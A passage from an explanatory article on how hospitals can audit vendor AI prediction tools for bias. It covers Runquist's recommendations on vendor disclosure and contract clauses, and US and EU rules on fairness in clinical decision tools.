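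Even if a vendor keeps its model secret, a hospital can run the test with the scores it already receives and its own patient data. But without the vendor's label and inputs, it cannot tell why the model falls short. Runquist urges health systems to demand that vendors disclose this information, and supplies sample contract clauses and a checklist for auditing a tool before buying it. Runquist also proposes a tiered approach for small hospitals and those that serve many poor patients. These hospitals may struggle to pay for repeated runs of a language model.

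US law does not prescribe a test, but a 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires health care providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or certain other traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. Because this duty depends on a tool's inputs, it might not cover a tool that uses none of these traits but learned from a biased label. The rule's general ban on discrimination would still apply.

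Another federal rule, issued in 2023, required developers of certified health-record software to disclose how they had checked their predictive tools for validity and fairness. In December 2025, the government proposed to drop this requirement. In November 2026, Runquist wrote that federal requirements were being narrowed, which makes a hospital's contract with its vendor more important.

The European Union's AI Act goes further, treating AI in medical devices that need outside certification as high-risk. Developers of these systems will have to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and document how they designed and tested the system. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The original law set August 2027 as the starting date for them, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as August 2028. The Act also allows developers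 to process data on ethnicity when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards, but this helps only where someone has recorded ethnicity.
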